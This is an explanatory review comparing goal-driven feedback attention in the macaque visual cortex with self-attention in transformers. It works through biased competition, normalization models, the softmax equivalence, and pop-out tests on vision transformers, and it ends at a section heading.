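# Top-down attention in the primate visual cortex and self-attention in transformers

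## What the visual cortex and a transformer do, and the claim to be judged

In visual attention, the brain selects part of what the eyes take in and processes it more fully. Self-attention is an operation inside the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models and many image-recognition systems. For each piece of the input, it computes a weighted average over all the pieces. Both give some inputs more influence than others, but researchers disagree about how much else they have in common. The plainest difference is that in primates, areas at the front of the brain send signals back to the areas that process the image first, changing what those areas do. A transformer that classifies an image passes it through its layers once, from first to last, with no path back.

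Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". This definition is broad enough to cover both systems, so it doesn't settle how alike they are.

### How the visual cortex handles an image

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Most of the evidence on attention in single neurons consists of firing rates recorded with electrodes in macaque monkeys.

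The receptive field of a visual neuron is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can drive that neuron. The neuron's response also depends on what the stimulus is. Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, describes a neuron in a mid-level area, V4, that fires fast for a red vertical bar and slowly for a green horizontal one. Its receptive field is about 5 degrees wide, roughly the width of three fingers held at arm's length. In an ordinary scene, several objects fit into an area that size, so the firing rate alone doesn't indicate which objects are present. The theory of biased competition starts from this ambiguity. It holds that stimuli compete for neural representation and that attention biases the outcome.

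Kreiman and Serre, in *Beyond the feedforward sweep*, count about thirty interconnected visual areas in the primate brain. The most important route for recognizing objects runs through a handful of them. Papale, Williford and colleagues (2025), in *Modulatory feedback determines attentional object segmentation*, trace it from the retina, through a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1), then to V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT), and on to the frontal cortex. V1 neurons have small receptive fields and respond to simple features such as the orientation of an edge. Further along, receptive fields grow and neurons respond to object parts and whole objects. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, activity in IT, the last visual area on the route, distinguishes one object from another despite changes in position, size, pose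 and background. This tolerance comes with a loss of spatial detail, and V1, with its small receptive fields, best preserves the object's exact outline.

The frontal areas represent the animal's goals. *Top-Down Control of Visual Attention by the Prefrontal Cortex* (Paneri and Gregoriou, 2017) reviews recordings that point to two of these areas. The frontal eye field, which also helps control eye movements, is a likely source of signals about which location matters. The ventral prearcuate area, just in front of it, is a likely source of signals about which feature the animal is looking for, such as a color or a shape.

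Three kinds of connection link these neurons. Feedforward connections run from earlier visual areas to later ones. *Shaping the Cortical Landscape* explains that neuroscientists take this order from an anatomical map by Felleman and Van Essen. Horizontal connections run between neurons within one area. Feedback connections run from later areas back to earlier ones, and *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex* describes them as a much denser network than the feedforward inputs.

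According to Papale and colleagues, feedforward input drives a neuron, whereas feedback mostly modulates it, which means that feedback raises or lowers a response the stimulus has already produced. Neuroscientists often express this as gain, the factor by which a neuron's response to an unchanged stimulus is multiplied. A neuron that fires 40 spikes a second for a certain bar might fire 50 for the same bar under attention, a gain of 1.25. With no bar in the receptive field, there is little response to multiply. The 25% increase in this example is realistic, since Lindsay gives 20–30% as typical when attention goes to a neuron's receptive field, with larger changes in later areas.

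Feedforward and feedback processing also differ roughly in timing. Kreiman and Serre assign the first 150 milliseconds after an image appears mainly to a feedforward sweep, which is enough for quick categorization, and the period after that to feedback. They call this division approximate because cortical activity is continuous. Both horizontal and feedback connections produce recurrence, meaning that a stage's output later influences that same stage.

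*Decoding face categories in diagnostic subregions of primary visual cortex* distinguishes "feedback", an anatomical term for a direction of wiring, from "top-down", a cognitive term. A top-down signal here means one from a higher stage that carries a goal or expectation and changes processing at a lower stage. Feedback fibers can carry signals unrelated to the animal's task, so evidence that activity returned to V1 is not in itself evidence that a goal caused it.

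Bottom-up attention goes to whatever stands out physically, such as one yellow object in a field of blue. Top-down attention goes to what matters for the current goal, as when a parent scans a playground for a child in a yellow shirt. It can target a location, a feature wherever it occurs in the visual field, or a whole object. People and monkeys can also shift attention covertly, without moving their eyes, which gives experimenters their cleanest test of its effects. They keep the image on the retina the same and change only the instruction, so any difference in a V4 neuron's response must come from inside the brain.

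### How the word "attention" reached machine learning

The term "attention" entered machine learning through translation software. In neural translation systems of the early 2010s, an encoder compressed the source sentence into a single vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector. Both were usually recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. These systems translated long sentences poorly because one vector had to hold the whole sentence.

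Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector $h_j$ for every source word. Before producing output word $i$, the decoder computed a fresh mixture of them:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

A small network scored each source word against the decoder's current state, and the softmax function turned the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to 1. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. Bahdanau and colleagues called this "a mechanism of attention in the decoder" and interpreted each weight as the importance of a source word for the next output word.

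The comparison with the brain was loose from the start, but it had some basis. The weights depended on what the decoder had written so far, so the selection changed as the task went on. However, the decoder only took different mixtures of the same source vectors $h_j$ and had no effect on how the encoder had computed them. Cortical feedback, by contrast, alters the responses of the early visual neurons themselves.

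In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues then removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention, largely to gain speed. A recurrent network has to work through a sequence step by step, whereas attention can handle every position at once, which suits the parallel hardware that trains large models. Their design, which they named the transformer, made attention central to AI.

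### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, vectors that each stand for one piece of the input. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. For images, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels cut into patches of $P \times P$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches gives 196. Each of these patches, in color, contains 768 numbers, which a learned linear map converts into a token. The model adds a learned position vector to each patch's token and puts one extra "class token" at the front of the sequence. It classifies the image from the final state of the class token.

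Self-attention then mixes the tokens. Learned matrices turn each token into three further vectors, the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (multiply the matching entries, then add) gives a score for that pair. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

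where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $QK^T$ holds the scores for every pair of tokens. Division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps them moderate: if the entries of the queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, and very large scores push softmax into a range where training barely changes anything. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total for that row. A token whose scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0 thus gives them attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplication by $V$ produces the weighted average of the values, and this average is what the token takes in.

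A transformer runs several such operations side by side, each with its own learned matrices. These are its heads. The original model had eight, with queries and keys of length 64, and it joined their outputs into one vector of length 512. A layer consists of multi-head self-attention followed by a small network, the MLP, that processes each token separately. Each of the two parts adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, an arrangement known as a residual connection. Leaving out a normalization step, layer $\ell$ of a vision transformer computes

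$$z'_\ell = \text{SelfAttention}(z_{\ell-1}) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(z'_\ell) + z'_\ell$$

where $z_\ell$ stands for all the tokens after that layer. The smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built has 12 layers and the largest has 32. The largest, after training on about 300 million images, reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what a photograph shows.

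Most of the dispute is about how the layers depend on each other, which the subscripts in these equations show. Layer $\ell$ depends on layer $\ell - 1$ and not on any later layer, so layer 9 cannot affect layer 3 in one forward pass (one run of the input through all the layers). Within a layer, however, information travels further than it does in V1. Any patch can draw on any other patch from the first layer onward, while a V1 neuron responds to stimuli in only a small region of the visual field.

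The original transformer has an encoder and a decoder, like earlier translation systems. In the encoder, every token can use information from every other token. The decoder generates its output one token at a time, and a mask sets the attention weights on later positions to zero. The decoder also uses cross-attention, with queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder. Basic vision transformers use only an encoder, while most large language models use only a decoder.

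### The claim and its parts

The claim at issue is that transformers lack the top-down recurrence of primate attention, and that this matters for interpretability and oversight. Interpretability means explaining a model's output by what happens inside it, and oversight means people's ability to check and correct a model's behavior.

In *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue on architectural grounds that vision transformers could capture at most the bottom-up part of human visual attention, because human visual attention involves feedback and these models are purely feedforward. They class self-attention as a horizontal process, in which positions at a single level of abstraction interact once per layer, and they consider the name "attention" a mistake. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional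 differences* also identifies top-down feedback as notably absent from most artificial neural networks.

Other authors see more common ground. *From generative AI to the brain* suggests that bottom-up attention could count as a variant of self-attention, which fits what Mehrani and Tsotsos concede. *The neuroscience of transformers* maps queries, keys and values onto the circuitry of a cortical column, a small vertical unit of cortex, but presents the mapping as an organizing hypothesis, not literal anatomy. If the mapping holds, cortex does something like self-attention locally, but a transformer would still lack a counterpart to the long-range path from frontal areas back to V4.

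A better reason for caution about the architectural half comes from Kreiman and Serre, who point out that a one-layer recurrent network running for $N$ steps performs the same computation as a feedforward network of $N + 1$ layers with identical weights in each. A deep enough stack could therefore perform the same computation as several rounds of feedback, if training produced suitable weights. It still couldn't run more rounds for a harder image, an ability they count among the main advantages of recurrence. A language model that generates text also takes its own earlier output as input, which is a kind of loop. "No feedback" accurately describes the wiring in one forward pass, but only experiments can show whether the function of feedback is missing too.

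The practical half of the claim does not follow from the architectural half. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", since anyone can print out the attention weights. If those weights do not reflect a goal acting on perception, an overseer who reads them as a record of such a goal will be mistaken. But a system without loops might be easier to trace from input to output than one with them.

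The claim therefore breaks up into questions that can have different answers:

- Is there competition? In both systems an experimenter can add a second stimulus and measure whether the first one loses influence.
- Does a goal bias it? This calls for the same image under different instructions.
- Does the bias come back from a higher stage? Finding a goal's effect is not enough here. The test is to silence the higher stage and see whether the effect at the lower one disappears. The form of the effect matters too: *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that cortical feedback for spatial attention is specific to the attended location, whereas the gradient-based tuning in its own models changes feature selectivity across the whole image.
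- Does it select whole objects? Enhancement should then cover all the parts of one object and stop at its edge, even where another object overlaps it.
- Does it remember what it has examined? People and monkeys tend not to return at once to a place they have just attended, an effect that psychologists call inhibition of return.
- Does any of this affect how well people can understand and supervise the model? Neither firing rates nor attention weights can answer that alone. It takes evidence that people predict a model's behavior, or catch its errors, better or worse depending on how the model selects.

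## How stimuli compete in the cortex and tokens compete in the softmax

### Biased competition and the two-stimulus experiment

In 1985 Moran and Desimone recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys while two stimuli lay inside the same receptive field. The neuron responded strongly to one stimulus (the preferred one) and weakly to the other. With both on the screen, it fired less when the monkey attended to the non-preferred stimulus than when the monkey attended to the preferred one. Moran and Desimone concluded that the receptive field shrinks around the attended stimulus, as *The Normalization Model of Attention* (Reynolds and Heeger, 2009) recounts. In 1995 Desimone and Duncan instead proposed biased competition, in which stimuli compete for what Desimone (1998) calls "control over behaviour". On this view, attention should matter much less when a stimulus appears alone than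 when it has competitors.

The theory assumes that stimuli compete even when the animal attends to neither of them, and that attention biases that competition toward the attended stimulus. Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone (1999), in *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*, tested these assumptions separately. To test the first, they recorded from 18 V4 neurons in a monkey that only had to keep its eyes on a central spot. A "reference" bar appeared in the receptive field, either alone or with a "probe" bar at a second location in the field. The probe was one of 16 bars, which combined four colors with four orientations.

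One typical neuron fired 11.75 spikes a second for its reference, a vertical green bar, and 4.51 for a vertical yellow probe. If the neuron simply added up its inputs, the two together would have drawn about 16 spikes. They drew 5.31. A tilted green bar drew 17.80 alone, and adding it to the reference raised the response only to 13.81. Both times the response to the pair fell between the responses to its members, which suggests a weighted average:

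$$\text{PAIR} = w \cdot \text{PROBE} + (1-w) \cdot \text{REFERENCE}$$

For this neuron $w$ was 0.67. The fit is fairly loose. It predicts about 6.9 spikes for the green and yellow pair, and across the 16 probes it accounts for only about half of the variation in the probe's effect. But in 71 of the 83 pairs in which the probe changed the response significantly, it moved the response towards the probe's own level.

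To test the second assumption, Reynolds and colleagues trained three monkeys to watch one location for a diamond shape and to ignore diamonds elsewhere. A cue marked the location only in the first few trials of each block, so the later displays were the same whichever location the monkey was watching. When the monkeys attended to the far side of the visual field, the average $w$ was close to one half in both V2 and V4. In V4, attention to the probe raised $w$ from 0.49 to 0.83, and attention to the reference lowered it from 0.60 to 0.21.

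These V4 figures come only from the pairs on which attention had a significant effect, a little under half of those tested. Over all the pairs in V2, $w$ moved from 0.53 to 0.67 or to 0.34, a smaller but still clear shift. Sundberg (2009) lists several other experiments with the same pattern. V4 responses to the pair also rose by roughly a tenth of the neuron's maximum when attention moved into the receptive field, whichever bar the monkey attended to, and a change of weights alone can't explain that rise.

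### Normalization as the mechanism

Reynolds and colleagues explained the averaging with a small circuit. Each stimulus activates its own population of input neurons, and each population both excites the recorded neuron and, through intermediate cells, inhibits it. If $e$ is the total excitation, $i$ the total inhibition, $m$ the neuron's maximum rate and $d$ a passive decay, the rate $y$ settles at

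$$y = \frac{m\,e}{e+i+d}$$

When $d$ is small enough to ignore, this produces exactly the weighted average. For example, suppose a neuron can fire at most 100 spikes a second. Stimulus P supplies 6 units of excitation and 4 of inhibition, so P alone draws 60 spikes a second. Stimulus N supplies 1 and 9, so N alone draws 10. Together they supply 7 units of excitation out of a total of 20, and the neuron fires 35. The response to a lone stimulus depends on the *share* of excitation in its input, but the stimulus's weight in a pair depends on its *total* excitation and inhibition. A stimulus that draws few spikes alone can therefore carry a large weight in a pair. This fits the neuron with the green reference bar, where the reference drew a larger response than 13 of the 16 probes but had only half the weight of a probe.

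In the circuit, attention multiplies the strength of every connection, excitatory or inhibitory, from the population that responds to the attended stimulus. Reynolds and colleagues used a factor of 5. With a factor of 3 in the made-up neuron, attention to P gives 19 units of excitation out of 40, or 47.5 spikes, and attention to N gives 9 out of 40, or 22.5 spikes.

All the connections in this circuit run forward, so competition between stimuli doesn't require feedback. Finding competition in a model therefore doesn't show whether the model has top-down attention. Feedback would matter for setting the factor, but the modelers set it by hand and wrote that the exact mechanism was unknown.

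Reynolds and Heeger generalized the idea to a whole population of neurons, using a principle that researchers had developed in the early 1990s for V1. Normalization means dividing a neuron's response by the pooled activity of many neurons. For a neuron with its receptive field centered at $x$ and a preferred orientation $\theta$, the firing rate is

$$R(x,\theta)=\left|\frac{A(x,\theta)\,E(x,\theta)}{S(x,\theta)+\sigma}\right|_T, \qquad S(x,\theta)=s(x,\theta) * \big[A(x,\theta)\,E(x,\theta)\big]$$

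$E$ is the drive from the stimulus. $A$ is the attention field, which assigns every neuron a gain, usually 1 and higher where attention is directed. $S$ is the suppression, a weighted sum of the drive over neighboring positions and orientations after attention has scaled it, and $s$ sets how far that sum extends (the asterisk stands for convolution). The constant $\sigma$ sets how much contrast the neuron needs to reach a given response, and $T$ is the threshold below which it does not respond.

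Because $A$ multiplies the drive before the pooling, attention raises both the numerator and the denominator. Attention to a preferred stimulus mostly raises the numerator. A non-preferred stimulus adds little to the neuron's drive but does add suppression, so attending to it mainly raises the denominator and the response falls. Multiplying every response by a fixed factor above 1 could not produce this decrease.

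The constant matters when there is only one stimulus. For a small stimulus of contrast $c$ and a broad attention field with gain $\gamma$, the model reduces to

$$r(c) = \alpha\,\frac{\gamma c}{\gamma c+\sigma} = \alpha\,\frac{c}{c+\sigma/\gamma}$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest rate the stimulus can produce. With $\sigma$ at 20% contrast and $\gamma = 2$, attention raises the response to a faint stimulus of 10% contrast by half, and the response to a full-contrast one by only 9%. A large stimulus combined with a narrow attention field gives a different result, an increase at all contrasts. Reynolds and Heeger used this to reconcile two V4 experiments, one that found only modest effects of attention at high contrast and one that found increases of about 20% there. This shows that the model can produce both results, but it is weak evidence that the model is right. They adjusted the parameters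 until the curves looked similar and did not fit the data, and nobody had measured how widely the monkeys spread their attention.

Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, made a more restrictive proposal and tested it harder. In their model attention works only through the normalization terms. Apart from an exponent for nonlinear summation, the response to two stimuli is

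$$R=\frac{N_1 I_1+N_2 I_2}{N_1+N_2}$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the direct inputs from the stimuli, and each $N$ grows with its stimulus's contrast and with attention to it. They fitted this to 25 neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, in one monkey. With four free parameters for 30 measurements per neuron, the model explained a median of 95% of the variance.

The comparison across neurons is more persuasive than the fit. In one task the monkey shifted attention between two stimuli of equal contrast, and in the other attention stayed outside the receptive field while the stimuli's relative contrast changed. Neurons that responded little to the change in relative contrast also responded little to attention, and the line relating the two effects passed almost exactly through zero. This pattern is expected if attention acts through normalization, but there is no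 obvious reason to expect it if attention has a separate gain control.

### Evidence against a universal average

Other recordings fit the normalization account less well. In *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* (2015), Sanayei, Herrero and colleagues compared models in which attention feeds into normalization with models in which it bypasses normalization. The bypass models described the data better in most V1 neurons. They also cite a V4 study in which attention worked through normalization in fewer than 40% of neurons. The V1 test is less direct than the others because V1 receptive fields are too small for two separate stimuli. Sanayei and colleagues instead surrounded a central bar with other bars and used the resulting suppression to measure normalization. Still, the result makes it unlikely that one equation describes attention throughout the visual cortex.

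Another objection is that researchers usually average a neuron's firing over many trials, which can hide what happened on each one. If the made-up neuron averages 35 spikes a second with P and N, it might fire about 35 on every trial, or it might fire 60 on half of the trials, as if only P were there, and 10 on the other half.

Li, Kozyrev and colleagues (2016), in *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli*, tried to determine whether neurons average two stimuli or respond mainly to one of them on each trial. They showed two monkeys a pair of dot patterns inside the receptive field of an MT neuron, moving in directions 120 degrees apart, and analyzed the timing of individual spikes in 109 neurons. For most neurons, the model in which one stimulus dominates on each trial did better than the averaging model, though some neurons seemed to average. The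 data were limited to at most half a second per trial and typically four trials per direction when the monkey attended to the central spot, so the analysis depends a good deal on the statistical model of the spikes.

If Li and colleagues are right, the trial averages of 1999 can still be correct, but attention might raise the *proportion* of trials on which P dominates, which is not what the equations describe. With P dominant on three trials in four, the made-up neuron again averages 47.5, though it never fires at that rate. Li and colleagues point out that alternation keeps the identities of two stimuli in the same receptive field separate, whereas a blend would lose them. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* mentions a further exception in recordings from category-selective areas of the monkey brain, where the response to a pair often matches the response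 to one stimulus instead of an average. The normalization model can also produce that outcome, so these recordings count against simple averaging more than against normalization.

### The same calculation in a softmax

The made-up neuron's response to the pair can be written with a gain $g$ for each stimulus:

$$R=\frac{g_P \cdot 60+g_N \cdot 10}{g_P+g_N}$$

Now consider a token in a transformer that takes in a weighted average of two values, 60 from token P and 10 from token N. With attention scores $s_P$ and $s_N$, softmax gives

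$$\text{output}=\frac{e^{s_P} \cdot 60+e^{s_N} \cdot 10}{e^{s_P}+e^{s_N}}$$

The two formulas are the same if $g=e^{s}$. With equal scores, each token gets a weight of one half and the output is 35. Since $e^{s+\ln 3}=3e^{s}$, adding $\ln 3$ (about 1.1) to P's score has the same effect as a threefold gain. P's weight becomes 0.75 and N's becomes 0.25, so the output is 47.5. Adding $\ln 3$ to N's score instead gives an output of 22.5.

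Tokens compete in a softmax in the sense that one can gain weight only if others lose it. Weight and content are also separate in both systems. A transformer computes a token's weight from a query and a key and its content from the value, just as a stimulus's influence on a neuron is distinct from the response it evokes. These similarities don't imply that the most conspicuous token gets the most weight, which has to be tested experimentally.

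The match depends on a simplification in the neuron's formula above, which omits the constant from the denominator. The table shows the results with a constant of 0.2 and the drives rescaled to 72 and 12, so that P alone still gives 60 and N alone still gives 10.

| Situation | Softmax, or normalization with no constant | Normalization with a constant of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P alone, attention elsewhere | 60 | 60 |
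| P alone, threefold gain on P | 60 | 67.5 |
| P and N, attention elsewhere | 35 | 38.2 |
| P and N, threefold gain on P | 47.5 | 54.3 |
| P and N, threefold gain on N | 22.5 | 25.7 |

Softmax gives a lone token a weight of 1 whatever its score, so raising the score changes nothing. In the cortex, attention does raise neurons' responses to a lone stimulus, and the constant allows for this. The constant also explains why shifting attention between two stimuli has a larger effect than attending to a lone one. In the right-hand column, the shift changes the response by 28.6 spikes, nearly four times the gain for P alone. In a simulation by Lee and Maunsell, the ratio was about six.

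The constant also makes the response depend on the overall gain. Tripling the gain on both stimuli raises the made-up neuron's response from 38.2 to 40.6. Adding the same amount to every score in a softmax changes nothing, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. The weights always sum to one, so changing the scores can redistribute influence among the tokens but can't increase the total.

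### Where the likeness ends

The example had only one neuron and one receiving token, so it did not show the largest difference, which is that each token in a transformer has its own query and therefore its own set of weights. A vision transformer with 196 patches and a class token computes 197 sets in every head of every layer. One token may give P a weight of 0.75 while its neighbor gives P almost none, and neither weight constrains the other. Biased competition is about which stimulus the *animal* selects. In the model of Reynolds and Heeger, all the neurons in the population share a single attention field, which can have several peaks or favor a feature instead of a place. The equivalent in a transformer would be to add $\ln 3$ to P's score for every receiving token at once. Training could produce a similar effect through a key that nearly every query matches, but the architecture does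 not require it.

Attention weights also work differently from attention in the cortex. A neuron's response is a single number, and attention raises or lowers it without changing the neuron's preference for, say, vertical red bars. A token's value is a long vector, and the weights mix the values of different tokens. If P's value were (60, 0) and N's were (10, 40), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give (47.5, 10), which would be added to the receiving token's state. A high weight from another token does not make P's own token any stronger, whereas cortical neurons that respond to an attended stimulus fire more even when that stimulus is alone.

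This contrast is less sharp for the circuit of Reynolds and colleagues, where attention strengthens the connections from P's population without changing that population's firing, which is close to what an attention weight does. They chose this mechanism as a convenient way to implement a stronger signal, not because they had observed connections changing.

The origin of the bias matters most for the question of top-down attention. Self-attention scores come from the tokens themselves, the very material that is competing. A vision transformer that receives the same image twice produces the same weights twice. In the 1999 experiment the bars stayed the same and the weights changed, because the monkey was watching a different location. Reynolds and colleagues also often saw a neuron's firing rise when the monkey attended to a place inside its receptive field *before* any stimulus had appeared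 there. No stimulus can have caused that. (A model that reads text along with an image has the instruction among its tokens, so its scores for the same image can differ.)

Turova and Rolls (2019), in *Analysis of Biased Competition and Cooperation for Attention in the Cerebral Cortex*, analyzed how an outside signal could bias competition through feedback. Their network has two lower units, representing V4, and two upper units, representing IT. The units at each level inhibit each other, and connections run both up and down. Without the outside signal, the unit with the stronger input wins at both levels. When the signal is applied to the upper unit for the weaker stimulus, it travels down the feedback connections and, if it is strong enough, makes the corresponding lower unit the more active one. Turova and Rolls found that the required signal strength grows in direct proportion to the other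 inputs. They also give reasons why the feedback connections should not be very much weaker than the forward ones. In their simulations, the feedback connections had a third of the forward strength, which was weak enough for sensory input to still drive the network. A transformer's forward pass has no equivalent feedback route.

### Proposals that the cortex computes self-attention

Several researchers argue the opposite, that cortical circuits may carry out something close to self-attention. The most detailed proposal, *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (Granier and Senn, 2025), concerns pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. These cells receive some inputs near the cell body and others at the tip of a long branch that reaches towards the surface of the cortex. In this scheme, a cell in the upper layers receives a query at its base and a key at its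 tip, and multiplies them. The result goes to the tip of a cell in the deeper layers, where it scales the value arriving at that cell's base. Each cortical area corresponds to one attention head. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with every cortical area, supplies the tokens and collects the output.

Granier and Senn support each part of their scheme with existing measurements. Input to the tip of a deep pyramidal cell multiplies the cell's output, and silencing upper-layer cells changes the gain of deeper ones. The scheme needs $n^2$ small columns of cells for $n$ tokens, and they note that the whisker area of the rodent cortex has about 33 large columns, each with room for about 33 small ones.

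Softmax itself didn't survive the translation. Granier and Senn judge that it "appears hard to implement neuronally" and replace it with a version known as linear attention:

$$\kappa(k_j,q_i)=\frac{\phi(k_j)^T\phi(q_i)}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i=\sum_{j'}\phi(k_{j'})^T\phi(q_i)$$

Here $\phi$ is a function that keeps all entries positive, and $Z_i$ is the pooled activity of the upper-layer cells. Dividing by $Z_i$ is a form of normalization, for which there was already good evidence. The new claim is that cortical cells match a query from one item against a key from every other item. The cited experiments show that cells can multiply and divide, but they don't test whether a cell's firing follows the match between two particular items. The scheme also needs many copies of the same connection strengths, and Granier and Senn leave open which neural mechanisms would let a brain learn them.

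*The neuroscience of transformers*, by König and Negrello, assigns the queries to long-range feedback connections that carry goals and predictions, the keys to horizontal connections, and the values to the forward stream. In Granier and Senn's circuit, by contrast, the queries come up from the thalamus, from the same sequence as the keys and values. The two mappings disagree about the source of the queries, which is precisely what separates a transformer from top-down attention. If goals supply the queries, cortex has the outside bias that an image-only transformer lacks, and König and Negrello list transformers' lack of top-down influence during a pass as a difference between the two systems. The disagreement also suggests that anatomy alone doesn't constrain such mappings very much, since two careful ones can place the queries in such different pathways.

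Garavaglia and Giunti (2026), in *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads*, propose that groups of columns in the temporal lobe's language areas could work as attention heads, but they say it is not yet known whether the required organization exists. They make a testable prediction that more nerve fibers run from these areas to the frontal language areas than run back. They derive this from counting channels in a transformer whose heads are in one area and whose other operations are in another. But for a standard 12-layer model, the ratio is only 12 to 11, and a surplus of forward fibers could have many causes.

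*Brain-AI convergence* (Ohmae and Ohmae, 2026) argues more broadly that the neocortex and transformers arrived at similar principles, including attention-based processing. Part of the evidence is that activity in the brain's language areas resembles activity in models trained to predict the next word more than activity in other language models. But this compares what the two systems represent, and the resemblance could come from the shared task of prediction rather than from self-attention.

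The normalization models were tested more strictly. Lee and Maunsell had to account for the firing rates of individual neurons as contrast and attention varied, using one set of parameters per neuron, so their model could have failed. A comparable test of cortical self-attention would vary one item's query and another's key separately, and check whether the second item's influence on the first follows the product of the query and key.

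## Testing whether self-attention picks out what stands out

The token that gets the most weight in a softmax need not represent the part of the image that a person would notice first. Psychologists use the term salience for what "makes some items in the world stand out from their neighbors", a definition quoted by Mehrani and Tsotsos. The clearest case is pop-out. For example, people find one red bar among green ones almost immediately. Researchers call the odd item a singleton and the others distractors.

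Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* that a visual neuron responds more weakly to a stimulus when the surroundings resemble it, and escapes this suppression when they differ. This would favor a singleton, because neurons responding to the green bars suppress one another while those responding to the red bar keep most of their response. The normalization pool described in the previous section has the same effect if it draws mainly on neurons with similar preferences.

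Pop-out does not require a goal or a signal from a higher area, so it is a fair test for a feedforward model. Mehrani and Tsotsos argue that vision transformers have bottom-up attention at most, and therefore tested whether the models single out an odd item.

### The tests of 2023

Mehrani and Tsotsos tested 11 pretrained models based on five designs. ViT is the original vision transformer. DeiT and BEiT keep its structure but change the training. Swin limits self-attention to local windows that shift between layers, and it processes the image at several scales. CvT adds convolution, in which a small filter slides across the image. The results describe small models from 2020 and 2021, with between 5 million and 86 million parameters (learned numbers).

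Mehrani and Tsotsos's "attention maps" show the output of the self-attention step, just before the model adds it to each token's previous state, rather than the attention weights. Each entry of the output vector, called a channel, gives one map over the image. They chose the output because it changes later processing, whereas the usual pictures of attention weights show only which patches matter to one chosen token. They also made "feature maps" from the tokens after the addition, and left the class token out of both.

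One experiment measured grouping. Each of 1,800 images held four rows of small shapes, and the rows alternated between two groups that differed in a single feature: hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size. For each channel they computed a grouping index

$$GI=\frac{|A_{g1}-A_{g2}|}{A_{g1}+A_{g2}}$$

where $A_{g1}$ and $A_{g2}$ are the map's average values over the two groups. The index is 0 if the groups have the same average and 1 if one of them has an average of zero. An index of 0.2 means that one average is one and a half times the other. In the ViT, the mean index exceeded 0.2 in every layer, and for hue it exceeded 0.6 in the first layer. Almost all layers of the other models also had an index clearly above zero.

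That is weaker evidence of grouping than it may seem. The index cannot be negative, so any difference between the groups pushes its average above zero. A channel that encodes redness would also score high on red and green shapes, even if no token had received information from another. To show that self-attention did the grouping, one would have to find that tokens in the same group were more alike after the self-attention step than before it.

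Mehrani and Tsotsos also divided the higher of the two group averages by the background average. In the ViT, this ratio stayed above 1 but fell steeply from the early layers to the late ones, which means the shapes became harder to tell apart from the background.

The other experiment tested for pop-out on two sets of images that Kotseruba and colleagues published in 2019. The synthetic set, P3, has 2,514 images, each with a 7 by 7 grid of items in which one differs in color, orientation or size. The natural set, O3, has 2,001 photographs, each showing a group of similar objects with one that stands out. Mehrani and Tsotsos averaged over all the channels to get one salience map per layer.

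For P3, the researchers treated the highest point of the map as the model's first fixation. If it missed the target, they masked a small circle there and moved to the next highest point. They estimated that random fixations would find the target 6% of the time within 15 fixations, 10% within 25, 20% within 50 and 40% within 100. These rates follow if each circle is as wide as one of the ViT's patches and so covers about 1/250 of the image. The rates are only a rough baseline for the models with other patch sizes.

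Most of the attention maps did no better than chance. In the ViT, detection peaked in the early layers and fell below chance in most of the later ones. The feature maps generally beat chance, mostly because of the color targets. Detection of orientation and size targets stayed near chance in the ViT with either kind of map.

A map unrelated to the target would peak on it at the chance rate, so the maps that score below chance must systematically peak elsewhere, on the distractors or the background.

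For the photographs, Mehrani and Tsotsos divided the map's maximum on the target by its maximum on the distractors. A salient target should give a ratio above 1. The ratio was below 1 in every layer of every model, except some later layers of two BEiT versions. They compared this with 1.4 for the best salience model that Kotseruba and colleagues had tested.

However, this measure is harsh when a photograph has many distractors. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025), which reuses both image sets, reports from 2 to more than 50 distractors per photograph. If a map were pure noise, the highest value among 50 distractors would nearly always exceed the target's. A ratio below 1 therefore shows that the map failed to single out the target, but not that the model suppressed it.

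### Is self-attention a form of grouping?

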